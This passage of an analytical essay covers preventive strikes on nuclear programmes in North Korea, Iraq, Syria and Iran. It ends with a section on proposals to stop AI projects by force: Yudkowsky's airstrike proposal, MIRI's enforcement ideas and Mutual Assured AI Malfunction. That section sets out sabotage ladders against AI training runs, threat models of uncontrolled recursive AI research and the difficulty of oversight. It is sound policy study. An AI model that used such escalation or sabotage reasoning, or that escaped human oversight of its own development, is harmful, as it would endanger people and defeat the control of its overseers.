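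Barnett's team studied artillery as a weapon of terror. They varied the target and the length of the attack, from one minute to an hour, and made assumptions about how many people would be outdoors, indoors or underground. The results are easy to misread because "casualties" includes the wounded. International Business Times, for example, reported that the guns could "kill up to 200,000" people in an hour, and placed all the deaths in Seoul.

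Barnett's figures for deaths in Seoul are closer to Anderson and Press's than the headlines suggest. The RAND team estimates that a one-hour attack would kill between about 6,600 and 10,700 people, against 2,600 in Anderson and Press's most plausible case and 4,600 in their worst. Most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about counter-fire. The RAND researchers thought the allies would struggle to hit guns that could return to underground shelters, while Anderson and Press expected modern guided weapons to destroy them fairly quickly. The RAND toll would also rise if the shelling lasted longer than an hour.

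38 North's study assumes that North Korea, believing its regime is about to fall, fires all 25 of its nuclear weapons at Seoul and Tokyo. Because some missiles would fail or be intercepted, the study estimates casualties with 20%, 50% and 80% of the warheads exploding. It counts only blast deaths and injuries, not those from fallout. It would overstate the deaths if North Korea, as seems likely, aimed some weapons at ports and air bases or kept some in reserve.

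These figures imply very roughly 100,000 deaths for each smaller bomb that explodes over one of the cities. Suppose a strike leaves one weapon out of 20, and that weapon has an even chance of reaching a city and exploding. The expected death toll is 50,000, about twenty times what Anderson and Press expect from the guns in a crisis. If three weapons out of 60 survive, each with the same odds, it is 150,000. Artillery had been the main obstacle in 1994, but by 2017 a disarming strike would have carried an expected death toll on this scale even if the allies could have silenced every gun.

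Anderson and Press warn that if the allies can destroy the North's artillery as quickly as the pair's own low estimates imply, nuclear use might become more likely. The North's army might start to collapse, and its leaders would be under pressure to threaten or use nuclear weapons to stop the fighting.

### How close the strike was

Mattis never ruled out force in public, but he said that a war in Korea would be "probably the worst kind of fighting in most people's lifetimes". In August 2017 he and the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, wrote that the United States wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and had no interest in overthrowing its government. By February 2018 the administration was playing down the idea of a limited strike, and Susan Thornton, a senior diplomat, told the Senate that as she understood it there was no "bloody nose" strategy. In March Trump agreed to meet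 Kim.

It is hard to tell how close the United States came to attacking. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and an administration that wanted to frighten North Korea would have welcomed the stories. The treatment of Cha is perhaps the best sign that some officials were seriously considering a strike, because a government that was only bluffing had less reason to give up an ambassador over the plan. Even this is ambiguous, since an envoy known to oppose the strike would also have weakened the bluff.

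## 2018 to 2026: a force built to survive attack, and the contrast with Iran

After the crisis of 2017, Trump and Kim met three times. In Singapore in June 2018, they issued a joint statement on security guarantees and a North Korean commitment to denuclearisation (Cole 2026, *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*). In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon in return for relief from the five most damaging of the 11 UN sanctions resolutions. Trump said this amounted to lifting all the sanctions, pointed to nuclear sites outside Yongbyon and walked out (Croucher 2026, *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man*). They met again at the inter-Korean border in June 2019 but reached no lasting agreement. Yongbyon had been nearly the whole known programme in 1994, but by 2019 Kim could offer to give it up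 and still expect to keep his bombs and his other centrifuges.

### The arsenal in 2026

The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough fissile material for at least 30 more. Its estimate a year earlier was 50 warheads, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). South Korean figures are higher. Han's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) gives a range of 60 to 100 weapons, with material for 7 to 18 more each year. Lee Jae Myung, South Korea's president, said in January that the North was making enough material for up to 20 weapons a year.

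Much of the disagreement probably comes from centrifuges that no outsider has seen. Croucher reports that in September 2026 the IAEA used satellite images and North Korea's own photographs to identify a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades. Hecker's hosts told him in 2010 that their 2,000 centrifuges formed six cascades. If the new plant is full of similar cascades, it holds more than 9,000 centrifuges and could make enough material for roughly five to nine bombs a year.

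Mobility now protects the arsenal at least as much as numbers do. The three ICBMs that North Korea flew in 2017 burned liquid fuel, which crews normally load shortly before launch. Newer ones, including the Hwasong-20 unveiled in 2025, use solid fuel, which is already in the missile when it leaves the factory. A solid-fuel launcher can wait in a tunnel, drive out and fire with fewer support vehicles and much less time in the open. Suppose an attacker's sensors check each stretch of road every 30 minutes, and a weapon takes 10 minutes to arrive after a launcher is spotted. The attacker will always catch a crew that needs 40 minutes in the open, but will catch one that needs 15 minutes only one time in six.

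North Korea has also built several kinds of missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Han lists close-range and short-range ballistic missiles and cruise missiles meant for the battlefield, and SIPRI adds medium-range missiles that manoeuvre to evade defences. An attacker has to find all of these, and may not know which ones carry nuclear warheads. North Korea's exercises now simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airbases and command posts, so the airbases allied aircraft would use to hunt the launchers could be among the first targets in a war. Han thinks the ICBMs are instead meant to make Washington hesitate before coming to South Korea's aid.

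An attacker might instead try to kill Kim, or cut him off from his forces, before he could order a launch. A 2022 North Korean law is meant to defeat that plan. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) points out that, under the law, the North's nuclear weapons launch automatically if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" could mean a standing order to missile officers rather than a machine. Outsiders don't know whether the officers could or would carry it out, but an attacker would have to allow for the possibility. The arrangement is also dangerous for North Korea, because a false report of Kim's death or a broken communications link could start a nuclear war by accident.

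The North has since revised its constitution to describe itself as a "responsible nuclear weapons state" and to include rules for commanding its nuclear forces. Han reads this as effectively ruling out a traditional disarmament deal. Kim could presumably have the text changed again, so the revision is better evidence of his current aims than of a permanent refusal to disarm.

### Kill Chain

South Korea has a plan for using force against these missiles, called Kill Chain. It developed the plan from about 2012, alongside missile defences and a separate plan for massive retaliation against the North's leadership. Satellites, drones and radar would look for missiles that the North was about to fire, and South Korean missiles and aircraft would try to destroy them before launch. The original goal was to hit a missile within about 30 minutes of detecting it.

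Kill Chain is a plan for preemptive strikes, whereas the attacks that Americans debated in 1994, 2006 and 2017 would have been preventive. If North Korea really is about to fire nuclear missiles, war is coming anyway, so a strike adds almost nothing to the risk of war. In the decision rule q × H > r × W, r is then close to zero, so even a modest reduction in the damage justifies a strike.

South Korea also wouldn't need to destroy every missile to save lives. Suppose the North prepares ten nuclear missiles and South Korean defences intercept 60% of those launched. Without Kill Chain, four get through. If Kill Chain destroys five on the ground, two get through. At the earlier rough figure of 100,000 deaths per bomb, that might save 200,000 lives. But North Korea would still have about 50 warheads in tunnels or on launchers that had not moved. The same strike in peacetime would be a disaster,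 because it would leave most of the arsenal intact and give Kim a reason to use it.

The hard part of pre-empting an attack is knowing that one is coming, because North Korea tests missiles often and a crew preparing a test looks much like a crew preparing for war. If a strike would save 200,000 lives when an attack is real, but have an even chance of starting a war that kills 500,000 when it is not, South Korea's president should order the strike only when more than about 56% sure that the attack is real. Solid-fuel missiles take less time to prepare for launch, so the president has less time to become that sure.

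Kill Chain may also make a crisis more dangerous, because North Korean commanders who expect to lose their launchers on the ground have a reason to fire early. Hitting the North's command posts as well risks triggering the launch that the 2022 law requires, while sparing them leaves Kim able to direct his forces. Kill Chain is therefore a reasonable last resort for a government that believes the North is about to launch missiles, but it offers no way to disarm the North.

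### The reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel has destroyed two reactors, each in a single raid. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The reactor had not started up, so the attack did not spread dangerous radioactivity. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

The raid removed Iraq's most direct route to plutonium, but Iraq moved to secret uranium enrichment with far more money and staff. That programme ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or turned a hesitant effort into a determined one.

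On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American intelligence later described it as a nearly complete plutonium reactor of the Yongbyon type, built with North Korean help. Israel had first asked President Bush to bomb it, but he preferred diplomacy. The Israeli government did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years. Its silence let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, deny that there had been a reactor and avoid choosing between retaliating and looking weak. Syria never rebuilt it.

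The Syrian raid is probably the strongest case for preventive attack. The programme depended on one building that was slow to replace, it had not yet produced plutonium, and the Syrian government had reasons not to pursue the matter. Yongbyon looked similar in the late 1980s, before North Korea had separated any plutonium, except that the country could already shell Seoul.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

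Iran had a much larger, centrifuge-based programme, part of it underground. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, and over 12 days Israeli and American forces hit two enrichment plants at Natanz, a third inside a mountain at Fordow, and a large complex at Isfahan where diplomats said Iran kept much of its enriched uranium underground (Al-Monitor, 2026). Israel had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow. On 22 June American bombers dropped 12 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs there. The bombs left six craters, and CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* infers from satellite images that the Americans aimed two at each point.

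The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three plants, but they may not have destroyed Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had more than 400 kg enriched to 60%, and reaching that level takes nearly all the centrifuge work needed to make bomb material. Inspectors estimate that about 42 kg of it is enough for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Iran had threatened to move its uranium if attacked, and that Vice President JD Vance admitted the day after the American raid that the United States did not know whether the stockpile had survived. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again in a "matter of months".

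According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA still believed in November 2025 that the uranium had not left Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, although Iran could have moved it within those sites. The agency was relying on satellite images because Iran would not let its inspectors back in.

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026. Israel and the United States said they wanted to bring about regime change as well as hit the nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). CSIS's *Epic Fury* reports that American forces struck more than 2,000 targets. Natanz was among the sites attacked again. A conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April.

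In June the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). It gave them 60 days to end the war and settle the nuclear question, and that deadline was running out in August (WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026)). Officials who spoke to The Jerusalem Post two weeks after the deal thought Iran might stop enriching but keep some or all of its existing uranium. Fighting later resumed, and House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) reports no talks on ending it.

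How far the attacks set Iran back is still in dispute. Sources told The Jerusalem Post in September 2026 that Iran was running no centrifuges, could not easily reach its uranium and had lost the use of the vast majority of its nuclear facilities. They called this in many ways a bigger setback than the partial freezes of 2003–2007 and 2015–2018. The experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) agreed that the main sites were badly damaged, but warned that Iran might still hold enough 60% enriched uranium to make up to ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

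The bombs may also have missed an enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, Iran declared a new one at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the 13th. According to a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably stored there. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore the inspectors' access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

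In 1994 American planners had hoped to bury the plutonium at Yongbyon in much the same way. In Iran this seems to have worked for more than a year, but Israel and the United States had to bomb again. When the material and the engineers survive, an attacker can get a long delay only if it is ready to repeat the attack and accept retaliation each time. Nobody would have planned repeated attacks on North Korea with Seoul in range of its artillery.

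### Why Israel attacked and South Korea refused

| Case | Main target | Bomb material the attack would miss | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor, not yet running | None made in Iraq | None |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor, nearly complete | None known | None |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Enrichment plants, partly underground | Perhaps enough for ten bombs, after further enrichment | Missile attacks on Israel and American bases |
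| North Korea, 1994 (no attack) | Reactor, reprocessing plant and fuel ponds | Enough for one or two bombs | Planners expected a major war |

In 38 North in June 2026, Pyung Hwa (Tim) Park and Uri Kidron argued that these outcomes depended mostly on whether the neighbouring country was willing to accept the losses of a war. In their account, Israel stopped three programmes because it was willing, while South Korea was unwilling even before the North had tested a bomb. They examine three South Korean presidents, Kim Young-sam, Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun, and conclude that none ever considered force an option.

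Their argument fits the politics well. In Syria, Israel acted alone after the United States had declined, so Israel's own willingness decided the matter. Israel also started the 2025 war with Iran, and the United States joined nine days later. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, argues that the United States fought Iran partly because of pressure from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and that no country with comparable influence is pushing it to attack North Korea. 19FortyFive draws a similar contrast between an "allied veto" in Northeast Asia and "allied assent" in the Middle East.

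But a government's willingness to risk retaliation depends on how much harm it expects. Iraq and Syria did not retaliate, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025. American commanders thought a Korean war might kill a million. With W that much larger, a South Korean government as determined as Israel's could still have refused.

Israel seems to have become more willing to attack Iran when it had less retaliation to fear. For years Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, had well over 100,000 rockets and missiles, many of them able to reach Israeli cities, and Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites. It bombed them in 2025, the year after it had destroyed much of Hezbollah's arsenal. Other things had also changed, including the American president and the state of Iran's air defences, so the timing suggests a link but is far from proving one.

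The three successes are also less clear than Park and Kidron suggest. Syria fits their account, but Iraq went on to build a larger secret programme, which a different war ended, and their own title adds "for now" to Iran. In Korea, the decision to strike was never Seoul's alone. Perry rejected the 1994 plan because of the likely retaliation, and in 2003 the Bush administration was busy with Iraq.

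China's protection is a weaker explanation for the decision to hold back in 1994. China had a defence treaty with the North and resisted sanctions, but Perry and Ashton Carter described the danger as a North Korean attack on the South, and neither gave Chinese intervention as the reason. China mattered more for keeping the North's economy going while the country built its arsenal. An attacker today would have to take the possibility of outside help for the North more seriously. Han regards the North's 2024 treaty with Russia as a military alliance in all but name and thinks Beijing sees the arsenal as a useful counterweight to the United States.

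Others blame American diplomacy. Joel Wit, a former State Department official who worked on the Agreed Framework, laments in a recent memoir that successive administrations failed to reach a breakthrough with Pyongyang, and Victor Cha has also written that American strategy failed. Diplomacy did affect the timing, since North Korea left its stored fuel rods unprocessed during the freeze and separated plutonium from them within months after the freeze collapsed. But diplomacy broke down with both North Korea and Iran, so it doesn't explain why only Iran was then attacked. The United States made a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018, after which Iran enriched uranium to 60%.

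Nicholas Miller and Vipin Narang see North Korea as an outlier. It was poor, its ruler governed through personal patronage, and it faced the threat of preventive attack, so under most theories of how states get nuclear weapons it was unlikely to succeed. They want scholars to adjust the theories. Park and Kidron reply that the case is less strange given Seoul's reluctance. That seems right about the threat of attack, but it does not explain how such a poor country managed the engineering.

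MIT Security Studies Program's *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* points to the two countries' choices. Iran stayed just short of a bomb, hoping this would give it leverage without provoking an attack, while North Korea made steady progress towards a weapon. "Steady" doesn't fit North Korea's eight-year freeze well, but after 2002 it moved quickly from fuel rods to plutonium to a test. Iran spent years with a stockpile that alarmed its enemies and no bomb to deter them.

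Seoul's exposure to attack seems to best explain the early years, and it accounts for much of the reluctance that Park and Kidron describe. From 2017 on, North Korea's own nuclear weapons matter more. To explain why Trump attacked Iran and Venezuela but not North Korea, the Toda Peace Institute cites the North's ability to hit American targets with nuclear weapons and South Korea's reluctance to go to war. It also notes that Trump was more restrained in his first term, which is a reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable.

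### What the Iran war implies for threats against Kim

The United States and South Korea have declared that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South "will result in the end of that regime". Bennett, a defence analyst, argued in September 2026 that the Iran war had undermined this threat. On the first day of that war, the United States hit about 1,000 targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. They had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were and killed many of them, but Iran's system of government survived. Intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good, and under the 2022 law an attempt to kill them could set off a nuclear launch. Bennett concludes that Washington needs to reconsider the threat.

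The Iran war is an imperfect test of the declaration, which covers the allies' response to a nuclear attack. After such an attack, the United States could send an army and use nuclear weapons, which it did not use against Iran. Bennett's evidence is more relevant to the old proposals for a limited strike. In 1994 and 2006, and again in the "bloody nose" debate, supporters counted on North Korea's leader not to retaliate because a war would end his regime. If a huge air campaign with excellent intelligence could not bring down Iran's government, Kim has less reason to believe that a war would end his.

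The war could make Kim either slower or quicker to use nuclear weapons. If he thinks his regime can survive heavy bombing, he has less need to fire them in the first hour. But the Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* warns that the war could lead North Korea to use them earlier. It also expects Pyongyang to learn from how Iran's mobile launchers and buried depots kept the attackers from destroying its whole arsenal, and to bury and disperse more of its own forces. That would make a disarming strike even harder.

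### Deterrence, sanctions or a freeze

Outside powers can still try to deter North Korea from using its weapons, and deterrence has so far held. Han wants to strengthen it by giving South Korea a part in American nuclear planning and operations. Sanctions are working less well. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them, and SIPRI's estimate of the arsenal rose by a fifth in a year while sanctions were in force. Sanctions probably still make some parts and materials harder to buy.

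The main argument now is whether disarmament should remain the immediate aim of talks, as it officially is. The United States offers to talk without preconditions, but in October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio, with South Korea and Japan, reaffirmed the goal of complete denuclearisation. South Korea has moved further, with its unification minister, Chung Dong-young, saying in July that Seoul no longer required denuclearisation as a condition for starting talks, though it remained the ultimate goal. Cha, long considered a hawk, now favours a "cold peace" that sets disarmament aside for now.

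Croucher argues for a freeze. North Korea would stop making fissile material, let inspectors return to Yongbyon and enter Kangson for the first time, and declare its other sites. It would also halt long-range missile launches and formally give up nuclear tests. In return, it would get limited sanctions relief that Washington could reverse, and Kim would not have to hand over any warheads. At Han's estimated rate of 7 to 18 weapons a year, a five-year freeze would keep 35 to 90 weapons out of the arsenal. North Korea hardly needs the extra weapons to deter an attack, but they would make it easier to spare some for the battlefield or for sale.

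Ahn Ho-young, a former South Korean ambassador to Washington, objects that a turn to arms control would convince Kim that his nuclear ambitions "have been vindicated". Ahn warns that Kim would demand sanctions relief and a weaker American alliance with the South, and would spend the proceeds on his forces. Making the sanctions relief reversible would only partly address this, since nobody can take back money that Kim has already spent. Michiru Nishida, a former Japanese diplomat, doubts that Kim would agree to anything just because Washington had lowered its goal.

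Another objection is that other governments would conclude that they should build bombs faster. They can probably draw that lesson already, whatever the Americans call their negotiating aim, because Iran was attacked and North Korea was not. Giving Kim money and recognition could still make building a bomb more attractive.

Contact between Trump and Kim has so far produced little beyond public hints. In August 2026 Trump said he expected to meet Kim before the end of the year (CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* (2026)), but he went to China for a summit in November and returned without seeing him. Edward Howell, a specialist on North Korea, told Cole that Kim would agree to talks only if Washington accepted North Korea as a nuclear state. On 1 December Kim met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and three days later Trump said he would be meeting Kim "pretty soon" (Yonhap's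 *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026)). Rubio had said that week that the president was willing to meet but "not desperate".

On balance, the case for seeking a freeze first seems stronger, because insisting on disarmament has not slowed production and there is no longer a credible threat of force behind the demand. The biggest weakness of a freeze is verification. A freeze limited to Yongbyon and Kangson could leave other plants running, and the last freeze collapsed over an enrichment programme that inspectors had never been able to visit.

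## 2023 to 2026: proposals to stop an AI project by force

By the early 2020s, a strike on North Korea looked close to unthinkable. In the same years, a few writers began to argue that governments should be ready to use force against AI projects. They were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, and about superintelligence, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies train and run their most advanced models in data centres, which are huge buildings full of specialised chips. Like the reactor at Yongbyon, these buildings are expensive, slow to replace and visible from the air.

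### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

One motive is fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Such deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss whether AI could remove this ability, for example by finding all of an adversary's nuclear weapons so that an attacker could destroy them. Nobody knows whether this is technically possible, but a government might still act out of fear that it is.

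Two governments that both dread a war would normally be better off making a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives two standard reasons why they might fail to make one. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and neither can bind itself to keep a promise later. To illustrate the second reason, suppose two states are disputing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting a war, and each has an even chance of winning today. Each can then expect 40 from a war. Now suppose one of them will soon have an AI that raises its chance of winning to 95%. It could then expect 85 from a war, so it would never concede more than 15. The other state does better to fight now and expect 40 than to wait and get at most 15. The state that will have the AI could promise to go on sharing equally, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it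 had the AI.

The other motive is fear of an AI that nobody controls. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is greatest when a developer lets AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. This would put even the developer's allies at risk. A government with this fear should want to stop every such project, including its own, which leads more naturally to a treaty. A government that fears only domination has a reason to stop its rival's project while speeding up its own, so it is more naturally drawn to threats.

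### Yudkowsky's airstrikes and MIRI's earlier red line

In a 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international treaty to impose a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI. He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods. If a country outside the treaty violated the moratorium, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). The airstrike was the last step in enforcing an agreement that most of the article asked governments to make, though people often remember the article as a call to bomb data centres.

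Whether the proposal is reasonable depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. The decision rule q × H > r × W supports a strike if it is expected to prevent more deaths than it causes. Suppose a strike would remove a fifth of the danger but has an even chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, which means 50 million expected deaths. Someone who sees a 10% chance of AI killing all eight billion people would expect the strike to prevent 160 million deaths, so the rule supports it. At a chance of one in ten thousand, the expected number of deaths prevented falls to 160,000, and the rule opposes the strike. The rule supports this strike only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 3%. Informed people hold estimates on both sides of that figure, and there is no agreed way to decide between them. The example also favours the strike, because a fifth is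 a lot of the danger to remove by destroying one data centre when another developer could build the same system a year later.

A treaty would not by itself make it lawful to strike a country that had not joined, because treaties bind only their members. The signatories would need authorization from the Security Council, and the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI projects, can each veto it.

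MIRI's researchers have since worked on how an agreement could be enforced. They have described an "off switch", in which governments would first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work and could then use it to halt that work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* suggests drawing the line much earlier than most proposals do, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see a chip factory more easily than a change in a model's abilities. The Agreed Framework drew a similarly early line when it shut down the Yongbyon reactor, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have let North Korea run under inspection. MIRI accepts that an early line would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

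### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

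In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the argument from three premises: superintelligence would let whichever state had it dominate the world, a rival would rather risk war than be dominated, and the leading state would rather slow down than fight. If all three are true, the leader holds back and the two sides reach a stable balance without a war or an all-out race.

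The argument also requires sabotage to be feasible, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it is. Developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against this, but only by spending time and money that it would otherwise put into research.

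The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage, to find out what its rival was doing, and move on to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It would then turn to open cyberattacks, and after those to physical attacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on the energy supply for training as well as on the computing hardware. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is meant to give the rival a chance to back down before the next. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, thought this was not very different from Yudkowsky's proposal, except that Yudkowsky had described only the airstrike and not the steps that might make it unnecessary.

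Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a deterrent and as a description of the position that the AI powers are already in, not as a call to attack anyone. Their wording varies a little. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says in its summary that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", whereas another version says they "may threaten to sabotage" them. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that the paper could have separated description from advice more clearly. According to this commenter, the paper describes AI projects as vulnerable and rivals as having reasons to exploit that, and it advises states to keep their projects vulnerable because the alternative is a race between fortified ones.

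The distinction is hard to maintain, since a threat deters only if the other side believes someone would carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI on their own. They call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though strictly both are preventive.

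### Would the lead be large enough to fight over?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States and neither had made a sudden jump. China could probably also steal a leading model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. Nuclear states might protect their weapons well enough to keep deterring a rival with much better AI.

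The reply is that even a short lag could have large effects. If AI began to do the research and progress ran ten times faster, a state six months behind would lag by what used to be five years of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and regard it as the most plausible route to dominance. The first premise is therefore conditional, because states have a strong reason to attack only if they expect research to speed up a great deal and the leader to keep the results to itself. Theft would weaken that reason, and the defender in the comments counts it as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap without destroying anything.

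### What an outsider could see, and where to draw the line

Early-warning systems can detect incoming nuclear missiles, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that there is no equivalent for AI, because developers might spread their computing over many sites or conceal it, and because even an open project may not reveal how dangerous its models are. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. MIRI points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that engineers can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and tools. A foreign government would have to learn all this through spies.

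In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but attribute it to the AI race. They argue that rivals would be suspicious of each other's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that MAIM at least offers ways to reduce the suspicion, including inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are.

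MIRI considers this circular because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a line, but cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it until it has the inspections. The only way out MIRI finds is to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, which looks much more like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the suspicion would exist anyway, but that does not resolve the circularity. At Yongbyon, even inspectors who had walked through the buildings and taken samples could not establish how much plutonium the reactor had made, and plutonium is easier to measure than an AI's abilities.

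Both sets of critics also dispute the line that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The critics answer that a developer could approach this in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. If AI did its share of the research almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast when AI did half of the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and twenty times as fast at 95%. A rival that waited for research to become "fully" automated would have waited through nearly all of this speedup.

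David Abecassis has argued that a recursion could run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that with enough transparency states could agree on earlier thresholds. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

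North Korea's history supports the critics. Reprocessing the fuel rods was a far clearer red line than any proposed for AI, yet nobody attacked when North Korea apparently crossed it in 2003.

### Delay as a deterrent

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers watch training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference, and they could restore the last version saved before the damage. Malicious software can destroy hardware, as the Stuxnet worm did in Iran's enrichment plant, but MIRI estimates that Stuxnet reached only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. An AI developer's chips may be of several kinds and spread among several operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. Missiles would also have difficulty reaching enough of the hardware. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the United States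 and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but espionage, cyberattacks and physical strikes never halted development. The author admits that this is a small sample, and the players' assumptions presumably determined much of the outcome.

Rehman and colleagues raise a related problem. A state that stops its project under threat loses about as much as it would if it carried on and its rival sabotaged the project, so it has little reason to stop. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and trying costs 5. If the only penalty is failure, the state should try unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 95% chance of working. If the saboteur would also inflict harm worth 50, the chance needed to deter the state falls to about 63%. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from threats against the project towards threats against the country, which are more dangerous to make and to carry out.

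Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to divert resources from research to protecting itself, and it might choose less risky methods if the threats were aimed at the riskiest ones. They hope only to delay superintelligence for some years while states work out something more stable, which is a more modest and more defensible aim than assured malfunction. The Agreed Framework achieved a similar delay, which ended when the two governments failed to agree on what should follow it.

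### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the biggest weakness of the threat is that the other side can deter it. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. The United States could also reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, fortifying them and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

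Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is what is coercive, and that the threat is a form of self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as officials understand the stakes. It might, but for now a government that bombed a data centre would have to persuade others that commercial research amounted to an armed attack. Under the mainstream view of the UN Charter, even an unfinished nuclear weapon does not amount to one.

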